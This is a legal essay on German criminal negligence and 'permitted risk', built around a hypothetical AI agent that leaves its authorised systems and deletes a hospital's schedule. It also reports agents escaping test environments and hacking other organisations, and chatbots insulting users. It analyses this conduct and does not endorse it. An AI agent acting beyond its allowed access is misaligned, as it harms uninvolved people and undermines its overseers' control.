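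Kalkar supports AI developers less than it may seem to. The court was reviewing a licensing statute, not deciding anyone's guilt. It also accepted only the risk that remained after harm had been practically excluded, and an agent that causes three harms a year falls far short of that standard. A developer can fairly answer that a reactor accident could kill thousands, and that the court itself tied the permissible probability to the seriousness of the harm. On that reading, the decision supports the principle of a residual risk but gives little guidance on how large the risk may be for a product like this one.

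### Four accounts of the doctrine

No German statute defines permitted risk, and criminal lawyers disagree about what kind of rule it is. Some doubt that it exists as a separate rule. According to Kızılırmak, they agree only that a person who stays within it is not criminally liable.

On the prevailing view, permitted risk limits the duty of care. The law demands only normal caution and permits whatever danger remains, even if an extremely cautious person could reduce it to almost nothing. For example, no court requires drivers to stay at walking pace, although doing so would make a collision with a child nearly impossible.

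A second view places permitted risk in the theory of objective imputation, where it prevents a harm from counting as the defendant's doing. For careless defendants, this view makes little practical difference, because creating a disapproved risk is equivalent to breaching the duty of care.

Older writers, and some current ones, treat permitted risk as a justification. A justified act meets the description of an offence but is lawful because it serves a more important interest, as when someone breaks a window to rescue a child from a fire. These writers see permitted risk as a special case of this weighing of interests, and include risky rescues and presumed consent under the same heading. The main objection is that negligence requires a breach of the duty of care, and a person who stayed within the permitted risk has not breached that duty, so there is nothing to justify.

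The most sceptical view is that "permitted risk" is only a label. Manfred Maiwald argued in 1985 that it groups together dangerous acts that are lawful for different reasons. A careful driver has met the duty of care, a boxer's opponent has consented to the fight, and a surgeon's unconscious patient would presumably have agreed to the operation. On his view, the label doesn't explain why any of these acts is lawful, and it adds nothing once the reason is known. Diethelm Kienapfel had made a similar point in 1966, arguing that in negligence cases the term describes a conclusion but provides no method for reaching it.

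Maiwald and Kienapfel seem right about this. It is circular to say that a developer may release an agent because the risk is permitted, and that the risk is permitted because the developer took enough care. But even Maiwald grants that the label is useful for grouping the cases. It also helps courts remember that the existence of a danger, even a known one, does not prove negligence, which matters in a trial where the prosecution can cite the developer's own failure statistics.

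### What depends on the choice

The accounts disagree about people who act with intent. Some writers argue that if creating a certain risk is lawful, it must be lawful whatever the person hopes or expects. This fits the imputation theory, under which a woman who sends her aunt on a flight hoping it will crash has not killed her if it does. Urs Kindhäuser disagrees. In his view, following the rules of care answers only the charge that a person failed to keep themselves able to avoid the harm. Someone who could have avoided the harm, and intentionally causes a result they recognise as probable, always breaches their duty.

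This matters to a developer who has measured how often its agents cause harm. If a court treated that knowledge as conditional intent, despite the doubts described earlier, a developer who had taken every required precaution could still rely on permitted risk under the first view but perhaps not under Kindhäuser's. The first view is preferable here. Every large car maker knows that some of its cars will kill people, and knowing the number more precisely should not make a lawful business criminal.

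In 1939 Welzel warned that clever criminals might use permitted risk as cover for harm they wanted to cause. Kızılırmak replies that anyone who intends harm should be prosecuted for an intentional crime. That reply is sound for someone who only pretends to take care, such as a developer who delivers an agent to a particular customer knowing that it will attack a particular hospital. It does not settle the case of someone who stays within the rules but hopes that harm will result.

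Treating permitted risk as a justification may also limit what the victim is allowed to do. Suppose the hospital's administrator sees the agent deleting the schedule and can stop it only by crashing the software firm's server. Critics of the justification account point out that a person has to tolerate a justified act, so if releasing the agent were justified, the hospital could not rely on self-defence or necessity to crash the server. Necessity is the more likely plea, since an AI agent does not act in the legal sense and so can hardly be an attacker. Defenders of the account could answer that permission to take a risk is not permission to inflict the harm. But then permitted risk does not work as other justifications do, and it is simpler to say that the developer was not negligent and that the hospital may protect itself.

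Another difference concerns offences that require no harmful result, such as drunk driving, which is a crime even if the driver gets home safely. If permitted risk only stops a result from being imputed to someone, it cannot apply to these offences, because they have no result to impute. This could become important, because Sachoulidou names new endangerment offences as one of the two main approaches to harm caused by AI, alongside permitted risk. In practice it may matter less. Fateh-Moghadam (2019) observes in *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht* that such an offence already makes the risk unlawful. Once parliament has made it a crime to release an agent without a certain safeguard, a developer can hardly plead that doing so was a permitted risk.

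### The Slovak provision

Slovakia is one of the few countries with a statutory rule on permitted risk. Kızılırmak quotes an English translation of the 2005 text, in which Section 27 of the Penal Code exempts someone who, "in accordance with the current state of knowledge, performs a socially beneficial activity" in production and research. The exemption applies only if the person cannot achieve the expected benefit without endangering a legally protected interest. It does not apply if the result is "evidently disproportionate to the degree of risk", or if the activity clearly conflicts with binding legal rules, the public interest, principles of humanity or good morals. Slovak commentators regard the exemption as a justification.

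The provision combines Löffler's weighing of benefit and risk with Binding's requirement that the risk be unavoidable. It gives a defendant a text to rely on, which German law does not, and nothing in the quoted wording limits it to negligence. But the hospital case would still be hard to decide. The developer's work is plausibly production or research, while the software firm was only tidying a database. It is also unclear how strictly to read the requirement that the benefit be unattainable without risk. The developer meets it on a loose reading, because any useful agent will leave its authorised systems now and then. The developer fails it on a strict reading, because the agent could have done the same work with the further safeguard and a third of the risk. The text does not mention the cost of precautions, so a court would still have to decide whether 500,000 euros a year was too much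 to require.

### What the permission covers

According to Kızılırmak, the permission covers both the activity and any harm that comes from its risk, as long as the person stays within the permitted limits. A careful driver is therefore not guilty if somebody gets hurt. If the permission covered only the activity, it would give drivers very little protection, because they would be acting lawfully only until an accident happened.

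Some writers apply permitted risk even to a driver who keeps to the speed limit and thinks a pedestrian is likely to step into the road. Others find it intolerable to say that a person may kill a pedestrian because the accident was unavoidable. They are objecting to a slightly different claim, since permitted risk gives nobody a right to kill the pedestrian and means only that the driver's conduct was not criminal.

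The permission also covers a useful business only when it is run under particular conditions. Kızılırmak imagines a self-driving bus that fails to recognise a child getting off and traps the child's hand in the door. Self-driving vehicles may prevent many accidents, but that does not mean society has to accept this one. The same applies to an AI agent that saves its users thousands of hours. Its usefulness is a reason to allow some risk, but the developer must still show that the risk behind the harm was one that remained after proper care.

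The permission also ends when the developer stops taking the required care. A manufacturer that sends an untested update to self-driving cars on public roads loses the permission, even if the earlier version was lawful. Because the required precautions change as knowledge advances, a developer can also lose it by continuing as before after a better method has become available and reasonable to use.

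Finally, permitted risk is a doctrine about punishment. It does not remove strict liability in civil law.

### Who bears the cost

In the hospital case, the developer earned money from the agent and the software firm got a tidy database, but the patient got no benefit and suffered a delayed operation and an injury. If the developer took all required care, criminal law treats the harm as a misfortune. Marburger acknowledges that anyone who sets a safety standard accepts the statistically certain deaths of a large number of people. He thinks it better to say so openly, because hiding it does not make the public more willing to accept risks.

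Opponents of nuclear power thought the policy itself was wrong. *Wehrt euch leistet Widerstand*, a text from the German civil-rights organisation Humanistische Union, argues that the constitutional right to life forbids calculated risks as well as incalculable ones. It holds that nobody may include the lives of uninvolved people in a calculation, and that the risk to them has to be excluded. It adds that calculated dangers tend to occur sooner than predicted. Its example is the collision of two jumbo jets on Tenerife in March 1977, which, according to the statistics, should not have happened for 30,000 years.

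The Constitutional Court did not accept this argument in the Kalkar case, and taken literally it would forbid road traffic. The argument is right about overconfident statistics, but that is a reason for caution with the figures rather than for a ban. It is harder to dismiss the narrower objection that a residual risk is a burden of all citizens only until an accident happens, after which one person bears it. Road traffic involves at least some exchange, since most people who face danger from other drivers also drive or depend on goods that others deliver. A hospital patient who has never used an AI agent receives much less in return for the danger.

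The usual reply is to separate compensation from blame. According to Fateh-Moghadam, strict liability in civil law makes those who profit from a technology pay for the damage it causes, so society can have the innovation without leaving chance victims to bear the loss. Criminal liability for the same harm would be out of place, because punishment confirms a rule that somebody has broken, and a person who creates only a permitted risk has not broken one. Fateh-Moghadam considers this reason more exact than the one lawyers often give, that punishment requires guilt.

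German law contains offences in which the defendant need not have been at fault for the final harm. A person who joins a brawl in which someone dies can be punished for taking part, without proof of having caused the death. A person who commits an offence while too drunk to be guilty of it can be punished for getting that drunk. In the late 1950s some lawyers considered recognising "risky conduct" as a third basis of liability beside intent and negligence. But joining a brawl is already unlawful and getting that drunk is at least undesirable, while releasing a carefully made product is neither.

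This is a convincing argument against punishment, but it answers the fairness objection only to the extent that civil law compensates the people harmed. Money cannot restore a life, and an insolvent firm may pay little or nothing. If the civil claim requires fault, the same precautions that protect the developer from punishment will usually defeat the patient's claim too, and the patient will bear the loss alone while others benefit from the progress.

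## How much care makes an agent's remaining risk permitted

Permitted risk protects only developers who took the required care, and no German statute fixes how much care an AI agent needs. Kızılırmak doubts that anyone could set a threshold in advance, even for one type of product, because the same kind of fault can do very different amounts of damage. A chatbot might insult a single user, which is a minor failure, but the chatbot Grok insulted thousands in July 2025. Yet Kızılırmak also wants developers to know beforehand which risks they may take. A court can come closest to this by judging developers on factors they could have weighed before release.

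### What a court weighs

German criminal lawyers consider the probability and gravity of the harm, how highly the law ranks the interest at stake, and whether the damage is reversible. A hospital with a backup can restore a deleted schedule, but an injury from a delayed operation may be permanent.

How much remaining risk is permitted depends on the activity's benefit as well as its danger. In 1975 the criminal lawyer Bernd Schünemann sorted risky activities by their value to society. Walking a predator through a public place is a luxury and is negligent unless completely safe. Walking a dog is common, and other people can take ordinary care around it. Road traffic is useful enough to justify a moderate remaining risk, and railways, which society needs, may carry a larger one. An agent that tidies databases justifies at most the moderate risk allowed for road traffic.

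In a more detailed scheme that Kızılırmak adapts from Schömig, the probability and extent of the damage determine the level of risk, which together with the social benefit determines the required care. If a court treats bodily injury as large damage, even a low probability of injury makes the risk high, and the developer of a useful product must then take increased care, as far as possible. A high probability makes the risk unacceptable, and the developer may not release the product without first lowering the risk. If all the harms in the hospital case were injuries, the agent's risk would be high when measured over one task, where harm is very unlikely, and unacceptable when measured over a year, where harm is very likely. The yearly probability is the better measure for judging the developer's decision, but it rises with the number of customers, so it would make almost any successful product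 unacceptable. A court that uses it should therefore also count the benefit from all the year's tasks.

Even a very useful product does not justify a danger that its developer could easily avoid. According to Eric Hilgendorf, the Würzburg professor who supervised Kızılırmak's dissertation, the law tolerates only the risk necessary for the product's benefit, and creating any further risk is negligent. Taken literally, this would require developers to adopt every safeguard that leaves the product usable, whatever it costs. The prevailing approach, however, lets the developer stop when further effort would be disproportionate.

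Kızılırmak argues that if cameras alone made a self-driving car 90 per cent safer than a human driver, and further sensors made it 95 per cent safer, the manufacturer would have to fit the sensors and could not refuse for the sake of profit or appearance. The example is persuasive because the sensors would halve the remaining risk, but it would be less so if they cost more than the car. Cost has to count for something, as Kızılırmak accepts elsewhere, though it counts for less where lives are at stake.

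How much risk is permitted also depends on who bears it. A developer may expose people to more danger if those people know about it and accept it, as patients may do when they choose a medical device that uses AI. Kızılırmak agrees with the criminal lawyer Susanne Beck that the permitted risk to uninvolved people should be minimal. The software firm could accept that the agent might damage the firm's database. The patient had not accepted any risk, and the developer could not have asked for consent, because nobody knew which servers the agent would enter.

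Kızılırmak argues that society need not tolerate a technology that benefits only a particular group, even if its developer takes the greatest possible care. That standard would rule out too much. For example, delivery vans mainly benefit the people who order things, but they endanger every pedestrian on the route.

### Driverless cars have a human baseline

New technology often reduces one danger but creates another. Seat belts occasionally trap people in a wreck, but in 1979 the Federal Court of Justice found that their benefits clearly outweighed this small risk. Drawing on the criminal lawyer Andreas Hoyer, Kızılırmak would permit an innovation only if its gain over existing technology clearly outweighs the risk it adds. To apply that test, a court needs a way to measure both the gain and the added risk.

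This is easiest for driverless cars, because humans drive on the same roads and there are long records of their crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. By its count, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (November 2026). On those figures, a court could hardly call it negligent merely to put such a car on the road.

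A company with a good overall safety record can still be at fault for a particular mistake. Fortune also reported that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. A human driver would be unlikely to make such mistakes. If such a mistake injured a road worker, a court would have to decide whether the company could reasonably have prevented it, and the overall record would not settle that question.

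General AI agents have no comparable baseline. Robotaxis and human drivers can be compared by the mile, but one agent task may take a minute while another replaces a week of skilled work. There is also no long public record of how often human contractors damage other people's computer systems during work such as tidying a database. A developer could pay contractors to do a sample of the same tasks and compare the mistakes, which would give useful evidence about ordinary errors, such as deleting the wrong table. The comparison would be less useful for assessing how often agents go beyond the systems they are authorised to use, because very few contractors would knowingly commit a crime such as breaking into a hospital's server.

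Developers may offer accuracy figures instead, but these can mislead when failures are rare. Yuan's *Lernende Roboter und Fahrlässigkeitsdelikt* (2018) gives the example of a program that has to find the one positive case among 100 and labels them all negative. The program is useless, although 99 per cent of its labels are correct. Similarly, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be correct on about 99.7 per cent of the tasks in the hospital case. A court should ask how many of the 3,000 departures the monitor catches.

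### How the Aschaffenburg accident raised the standard

In 2012 a driver near Aschaffenburg in Bavaria had a stroke at the wheel. His car had a lane-keeping system, which steers to keep a car between the road markings. Without the system, the car would probably have run off the road. Instead it continued into the town of Alzenau and killed a woman and her child.

Kızılırmak thinks the manufacturer had met its duty of care by the standards of the time, because nobody could reasonably have expected a lane-keeping system to stop the car when the driver fainted. Modern cars can take control in such an emergency, so manufacturers must now design them to bring themselves into a safe state. Kızılırmak also describes the problem as largely unforeseeable in 2012, but this reason is weaker, since drivers had suffered strokes and heart attacks long before then. A more convincing reason is that manufacturers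 did not yet have a practical remedy.

Similarly, doctors are normally free to choose a treatment, but they may no longer use an old procedure once a less risky one is available and current science calls for the switch.

A product's design has to meet the standard that applied when the manufacturer put it on the market; duties to monitor and recall it afterwards are separate. A car model may stay on sale for years, but an agent's developer may release a new version every few weeks. Each version should have to meet the standard of its own release date, so the developer cannot rely for long on what was acceptable when the first version came out.

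### Custom, recognised rules and current science

If a safeguard exists but few firms use it, the result depends on the standard a court applies. The court could look at what firms in the industry usually do, at the technical rules that specialists generally accept, or at the current state of science and technology. Legal writers use all three standards, which can lead to different results in the hospital case if no competitor has adopted the further safeguard.

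| Yardstick | When a precaution becomes a duty | Was the safeguard required? |
|---|---|---|
| Industry custom | When firms in the field commonly take it | No |
| Generally recognised technical rules | When specialists accept it and practice has confirmed it | Probably not |
| State of science and technology | When current knowledge shows that it works, even if few firms use it | Yes, if the evidence is sound and the burden reasonable |

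Custom is the weakest yardstick, because an entire industry can be careless. Recognised rules are easier to prove but lag behind new developments, as the Constitutional Court noted in the Kalkar case. In a field that changes as fast as AI, the third yardstick protects the public best but is the hardest to know in advance. Some writers consider the phrase "state of science and technology" too vague for criminal law and would punish only breaches of duties that a statute spells out.

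Kızılırmak would consider knowledge held by only a few advanced companies when judging those companies' own products, but not other companies' products. A developer that discovers a safeguard would therefore have to use it, while its rivals might not have to. This could discourage firms from looking for safeguards. The required care should therefore include adequate safety testing, so that a firm gains nothing by remaining ignorant.

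Hoyer reads the reference to science more strictly. Under a rule that refers only to the state of technology, a developer has done enough if nobody knows a less dangerous way to achieve the same thing. If the rule refers to the state of science, it also matters whether any available technology controls the danger sufficiently. If none does, the activity may be too risky for its expected benefit, in which case the authorities would not approve it and the developer could not release the agent.

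This rule could lead to a ban on AI agents, because developers know that agents sometimes leave their authorised systems and nobody knows how to prevent it completely. But the rule comes from statutes on nuclear plants and genetic engineering, where the operator needs a licence and a single failure could be catastrophic. Even the Genetic Engineering Act requires the expected harm to be weighed against the purpose of the release. No general licence requirement applies to software agents, and most of their departures from authorised systems do no damage. Hoyer's argument therefore supports a ban on agents whose failures could kill large numbers of people, but not on every agent with a fault that cannot be fixed.

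### Why following a standard is only evidence

When Yuan wrote in 2018, machine learning had no statutory or industry standards of conduct, and large software companies had only begun to publish best practices. Standards bodies have since filled part of the gap. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems and their risks.

Where standards are missing, courts can still recognise typical mistakes. Drawing on Yuan's work, Fateh-Moghadam distinguishes errors in designing the model, choosing the training data and checking whether the results are safe. Developers can usually foresee the danger of such errors. It is harder to blame a developer for faults that appear only when the system is in use.

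Following a good standard is strong evidence of care, and a developer who departs from one will have to explain why, but neither fact decides the case. A driver who keeps to a limit of 30 km/h must still slow down for an obstacle. Likewise, a developer may meet every requirement of a standard and then learn from its own logs how often its agent leaves its authorised systems. If the standard does not address that problem, complying with it is not enough.

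Some writers would acquit anyone who complied with a rule that lists all the necessary precautions. This is fair if the legislature intended the list to be complete, because people must be able to rely on the law. But it is hard to write such a list for a technology that changes every few months, and a private standards body has no authority to decide what is a crime. A licence has similar limits, because it shows that a product met certain requirements but does not cover everything the holder does with it.

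A developer's safety assurances can also raise the standard it must meet. In Hilgendorf's view, manufacturers must live up to these assurances, including those in their advertising. If the developer had told customers that its agent never leaves its assigned systems, a rate of 3 in 1,000 would be much harder to defend.

### What the EU AI Act could add

The AI Act, a European Union regulation adopted in 2024, sets more definite duties, which a German court could use as a guide to what a careful developer would have done. The provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, must identify foreseeable risks and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. The system must keep logs, resist attacks and allow a person to oversee and stop it. The hardest question is how much risk may remain. The Act requires the provider to judge that the remaining risk is "acceptable" but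 sets no figure for this.

The agent in the hospital case would probably not count as high-risk. That classification depends mainly on a system's intended purpose. The listed purposes include selecting job applicants and controlling critical infrastructure, but not tidying a software firm's database. The agent's intended purpose stays the same even though it unexpectedly reached a hospital.

The duties for general-purpose models, such as the language model inside an agent, fit the case better. All providers of these models must document them and give information to firms that build on them. Providers of the most capable models must also test them adversarially, by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce large-scale ("systemic") risks, and report serious incidents. If the developer in the hospital case built such a model itself, a failure to test for break-outs would be good evidence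 of negligence. Its lawyers could answer that the duty exists to prevent large-scale harm, so one patient's injury is outside its protective purpose. This answer is not very strong, because testing for break-outs generally helps prevent small accidents as well as large ones.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher ("The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", The Next Web, August 2026). The original timetable applied most high-risk duties from August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027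 and August 2028. Before a duty applies, a criminal court can treat the published text as evidence of good practice, but not as binding law.

Lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers testing. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026). In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

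The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Both sides can therefore argue from the text, since the agents acted on real systems but the companies had not meant to test them there. The dispute matters less for criminal negligence, because the exemption only removes duties under the Act. A developer whose test injures a patient is still subject to the German Criminal Code.

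Another worry is that industry writes much of the detail. Private standards bodies draft the European harmonised standards with the help of company experts, and a high-risk system that follows those standards is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Kızılırmak warns that people who help to write standards may also be protecting their own economic interests. There is no easy alternative, because the state often lacks the technical knowledge and cannot keep every rule up to date. But the presumption applies to compliance with the Act, not to guilt under criminal law, so a criminal court can hear independent experts and find that a standard required too little.

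### Whether AI already qualifies

Criminal lawyers disagree about whether the risks of AI can already count as permitted. Fateh-Moghadam holds that making, selling or operating AI systems without breach of duty is already permitted and socially desired. This is correct, but it does not settle how much care is required, because it assumes that the developer has not breached a duty. Hilgendorf takes a more conditional view, that a rational society would accept a new technology if it probably causes less harm than the old one. He expects court decisions and legal debate to help settle which risks are acceptable.

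Milan Schäfer offers a more definite test in a 2024 book on manufacturers' criminal liability for AI. According to Schiemann's (2025) review of the book, *Milan Schäfer*, the system must make fewer errors than humans in extensive and suitable tests, or, in exceptional cases, the same number. It must also perform at least as well as any technical alternative that is better than humans. The developer must have taken all reasonable measures to reduce the risk, and must have a qualified person check and approve each decision if this is feasible and would make the system safer. If the system is banned elsewhere in the law, that generally indicates negligence. Schäfer's example is a car that drives itself everywhere and in all conditions, which German law did not allow when he wrote.

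Schäfer compares systems with humans because banning every system with a foreseeable chance of error would also remove systems that make people safer. That is a good reason in areas where a human baseline exists. The test is hard to apply to AI agents because the result depends on which errors the court counts. The agent in the hospital case might make fewer mistakes than a human administrator inside the database and many more outside it. A court should compare the errors that endanger other people separately. Otherwise the developer could offset a patient's injury against the software firm's more accurate records.

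Kızılırmak thinks the doctrine of permitted risk can apply once developers have minimised the risks, the benefits clearly outweigh the remaining risk and society has broadly accepted that risk, but does not think this has happened yet. Until the risks are better known, Kızılırmak thinks permitted risk should remain very narrow, especially where life and health are in danger. Kızılırmak also reports a stricter view that AI systems generally fall outside permitted risk because they are opaque and autonomous, except in controlled settings where they endanger only a particular group.

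One of Kızılırmak's main reasons is the lack of data from real use. Permitted risk matters most when a technology is new, which is also when nobody has enough data to judge it. This reason is now much weaker for Waymo's cars but still strong for general agents. A developer can partly make up for the missing data by testing the agent thoroughly in a closed environment and then releasing it to a limited number of informed users, as Kızılırmak recommends for unpredictable software.

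The requirement of public acceptance is less convincing. Kızılırmak concedes that people judge risks unreliably, and many fear flying more than driving although driving is more dangerous. An engineer's guilt should not depend on such feelings. Kızılırmak would also weigh the wider effects of AI, including unemployment, energy use and the gradual loss of human control. A parliament can usefully consider these effects when deciding whether to allow a technology, but they are little help to a court deciding whether an engineer or manager was careless about one patient's safety.

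### A safeguard that no competitor uses

Releasing the agent without the further safeguard in the hospital case should not count as permitted merely because none of the developer's competitors uses it. The developer knows that the safeguard works and that it costs half as much as the harm it would prevent, and some of the people it would protect never chose to deal with the agent. On these facts, a court would probably find that the duty of care required the safeguard.

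The developer should not be excused from adding the safeguard because it might make the agent more expensive or less useful, so that customers would switch to more dangerous rivals and patients would be no safer. That excuse would mean no firm ever had to be the first to adopt a precaution. The rivals also have duties of their own, and once the safeguard is known to work, they too will find it hard to justify leaving it out.

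The fact that no competitor used the safeguard would matter more if the facts were less clear. For example, if the developer had only a promising laboratory result, and other firms had tried the safeguard and found that it blocked too much legitimate work, the developer could reasonably have waited for better evidence. It could also have chosen another equally effective precaution, because the duty to control the danger doesn't require buying a particular product.

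Even with the safeguard, about one harm a year would remain. Under Fateh-Moghadam's approach, that remaining risk would be permitted if no further reasonable precaution was available. Under Kızılırmak's, it probably would not be, at least until agents have a longer record. Under Schäfer's test, the developer would need the comparison with human administrators. It would also have to show why a person could not approve each connection to an unfamiliar server, since few legitimate database tasks would need such a connection.

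## What a developer could have foreseen

A developer who left out a required safeguard is guilty of negligence only if a careful person in the same position could have expected this kind of harm. Whether that is so depends largely on how a court describes the harm. At least three descriptions fit the hospital case:

| Description of the harm | Could the developer have expected it? | Who meets the requirement if courts use this description? |
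|---|---|---|
| The agent will sometimes do damage | Yes | Every developer of AI agents |
| The agent will enter systems it was not authorised to use | Yes, given the developer's own figures | Developers who have evidence of such departures or should have looked for it |
| The agent will delete this hospital's schedule | No | Nobody |

### What German courts require

German law requires that the defendant could have foreseen the result and the general course of events that led to it, but not the details. In Kızılırmak's example, the maker of a self-driving car must be able to foresee that the car may hit someone, but need not be able to foresee that it will fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky, as a Tesla did in a fatal crash in 2016.

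Courts treat this requirement as easily met. They usually ask only whether the final outcome was foreseeable, not the steps leading to it, unless the chain of events was so unusual that no careful person could have anticipated it. If the defendant broke a special safety rule, they take this as a sign that the danger was recognisable.

A court judges defendants by what a careful person in their field, with any special knowledge the defendant had, could have known when the defendant acted. For a developer, that usually means at release. The careful person need not be the best-informed person of the time. Kızılırmak compares this to the case of a mother who smothers her baby while she is asleep. She controlled nothing at the moment of death, so a court looks at the precautions she took before she fell asleep.

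Kızılırmak prefers to ask whether a risk was recognisable rather than whether it was foreseeable, because careful people also look for dangers they have not yet noticed. A manufacturer has to research and test how its product may fail, so it is no defence that nobody at the firm thought of a danger that a reasonable test would have revealed.

This duty has limits. In 2015 a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Its developers may not have had to foresee this, but developers of later robot vacuums do. People who know the outcome of an event also tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. If judges do not guard against this bias, they will find almost every accident foreseeable, and developers will in effect be liable without fault.

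The offence in the hospital case is negligent bodily harm, so the developer must have been able to foresee both the break-in and that it might injure someone. A court would probably find the injury foreseeable, although the defence could point out that only 3 of the year's 3,000 departures cause any harm and that most computer systems have nothing to do with anybody's health. Hospitals use the same internet as everyone else and cannot treat patients normally without their data. In 2020 extortionists who had apparently meant to attack Düsseldorf's university paralysed its hospital instead, and an ambulance had to take an emergency patient to another city, where she died. Prosecutors could not show that the delay caused her death, but the widely reported case showed how a misdirected intrusion can endanger patients.

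### Foreseeable unforeseeability

Gless and Wohlers (2019), in *Strafrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit für «smarte» Produkte*, use the phrase "foreseeable unforeseeability" for products that learn. The manufacturer knows in advance that such a product will do things nobody predicted. One of their examples is a lane-keeping system that has learned to recognise the yellow-orange markings at roadworks. It does well in validation and on test drives, but on the road, in direct sunlight, it mistakes a patch of asphalt for a marking and swerves. The engineers could expect it to misread the road occasionally, but could hardly have foreseen this particular error.

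This seems to leave only two options, and Gless and Wohlers find neither convincing. If the manufacturer must be able to foresee the specific event, no manufacturer is ever negligent. Criminal law would then have no response when a swerving car injures a pedestrian, and people who release a product they cannot fully control could use its unpredictability as a defense. If foreseeing the general possibility of damage is enough, manufacturers must expect any kind of damage and are responsible for all of it. That would in effect bring strict liability into criminal law, and could keep products that would save lives overall off the market.

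German law has never required a defendant to predict the exact course of events. At least in German law, then, the "responsibility gap", where nobody is responsible for the harm an AI agent causes, is narrower than some writers suggest. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that the developer cannot be responsible under the present law because the developer cannot predict what the agent will do. He draws on the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who described the gap in 2004 and argued that society can avoid it only by banning such machines. Krook would close it with new offences, including strict liability for developers in cases of public harm.

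Gless and Wohlers would weigh each product's risks against its benefits, and want the legislature to define at least roughly how much care manufacturers owe. In effect, they would make liability depend on whether the risk was permitted rather than whether the harm was foreseeable. This seems right, because even if every developer could foresee harm in general terms, the prosecution would still have to prove a breach of the duty of care and a link between the breach and the injury. A developer who took all the required care is therefore not guilty, however foreseeable the remaining harm was.

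A court still has to choose a description, and a sensible one would be specific enough to show a developer which precaution to take. The only precaution suggested by "The agent will sometimes do damage" is keeping the agent off the market. A developer who reads "The agent will enter systems it was not authorised to use, including some on which people's health depends" can see the need to confine the agent and test whether the confinement works. Naming the hospital would add nothing, because the developer would confine the agent in the same way whichever hospital was at risk.

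### The escaped tiger

The criminal lawyers Sabine Gless and Thomas Weigend reject the defence that an AI system is unpredictable. In a comparison that Kızılırmak adopts, they liken a developer who raises this defence to a zoo director who releases a tiger and then blames a passer-by's injury on the animal's unpredictable nature. Everybody knows that a released tiger may attack someone, even if the victim can't be predicted.

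Kızılırmak uses the tiger to separate typical from atypical risks. An attack on a few passers-by is a typical risk when a tiger escapes. Biting a hundred people at once, starting an epidemic or passing on personal data would be atypical, and the director does not have to expect any of these. Similarly, an accident caused by a self-driving car changing lanes wrongly is a typical risk. The car's software hacking into a bank would be atypical, and the manufacturer could not have foreseen it without special knowledge.

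Comparing the release of an AI agent to the release of a tiger is unfair in one respect, because AI agents are useful and nobody has a good reason to release a tiger. That difference affects how much risk the law permits, but not what the developer could foresee.

The bank example also shows that the same act can be typical of one machine and atypical of another. Breaking into a computer system is a bizarre thing for a car to do, but much less so for an agent that works on computers. What is foreseeable also depends on earlier incidents. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting abuse soon after its release in 2016. In Kızılırmak's view, this made it clearly foreseeable that the chatbot Grok might insult people when it was instructed not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The developer did not have to foresee whom it would insult or how badly.

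For new systems, that experience is often missing. Kızılırmak concedes that there is not yet enough data to say whether it is typical of a chatbot to pass one user's data to another or to deceive people to reach its goals.

One view is that permitted risk covers atypical acts, because people who follow the rules are entitled to trust that hidden dangers will not materialise. Kızılırmak thinks this would give developers unlimited licence. An atypical failure can be enormous, for example if all the self-driving cars in a city malfunction at once.

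Sport is a partial model for permitted risk. A footballer who accidentally injures an opponent while playing by the rules is not guilty of a crime, because such injuries are part of the game, but a boxer who strikes after the bell is not protected in this way. Lawyers have not settled how to treat freak accidents within the rules, such as a tennis ball hitting a player's head and causing a brain haemorrhage. Players have also agreed to play, whereas many of the people AI systems injure had nothing to do with those systems. This is one reason Kızılırmak wants to keep permitted risk very narrow for now.

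It is unclear how much this restriction changes. A developer who could not have foreseen an atypical harm was not negligent, whether or not the law permitted the risk. The restriction therefore matters only for failures that are rare but foreseeable, such as the citywide malfunction. For those, the ordinary duty of care already requires more precautions, because it rises with the possible damage.

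The deletion in the hospital case is rare but not atypical. The agent's job was to tidy a database, so once it reached somebody else's files, deleting some of them was an obvious thing for it to do.

### Morinaga and the apprehension theory

Japanese courts have come close to accepting the most general description. In 1955, arsenic in powdered milk from the Morinaga company made more than 12,000 infants ill and killed more than 100. The company's factory in Tokushima added a phosphate to the milk as a stabiliser, but the supplier had delivered an industrial by-product that contained arsenic.

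The Tokushima District Court acquitted the factory's managers in 1963 because they could not have foreseen this. An appeal court overturned the acquittals, and in 1973 the district court retried the case and convicted the production manager. It reasoned that anyone who puts a chemical not made for food into baby milk should feel uneasy about what it may contain. The court held that this unease was enough to require the factory to order a product of guaranteed quality or test what it received.

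The criminal lawyer Hideo Fujiki defended this reasoning, which became known as the apprehension theory (*kigukan-setsu*). Under it, people are negligent if they have reason to fear that something may go wrong and fail to take reasonable measures to remove that fear, even if they could not have foreseen the particular harm. The theory is attractive for new technologies because, without it, the first victims of an unknown danger can never show that anyone was negligent.

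Most Japanese courts and scholars have not followed Fujiki. In 1976 the Sapporo High Court decided a case in which a nurse had connected the cables of an electric scalpel wrongly. The current burned a child's leg, and part of it had to be amputated. The court warned that negligence would have no clear limits if a vague feeling of unease were enough. It required that the defendant could have foreseen the particular kind of result and the essential part of the causal course, which is close to the German rule. The nurse was guilty even on this stricter test, because she could have known that wrongly connected cables might injure the patient, although she could not have explained how the burn would happen.

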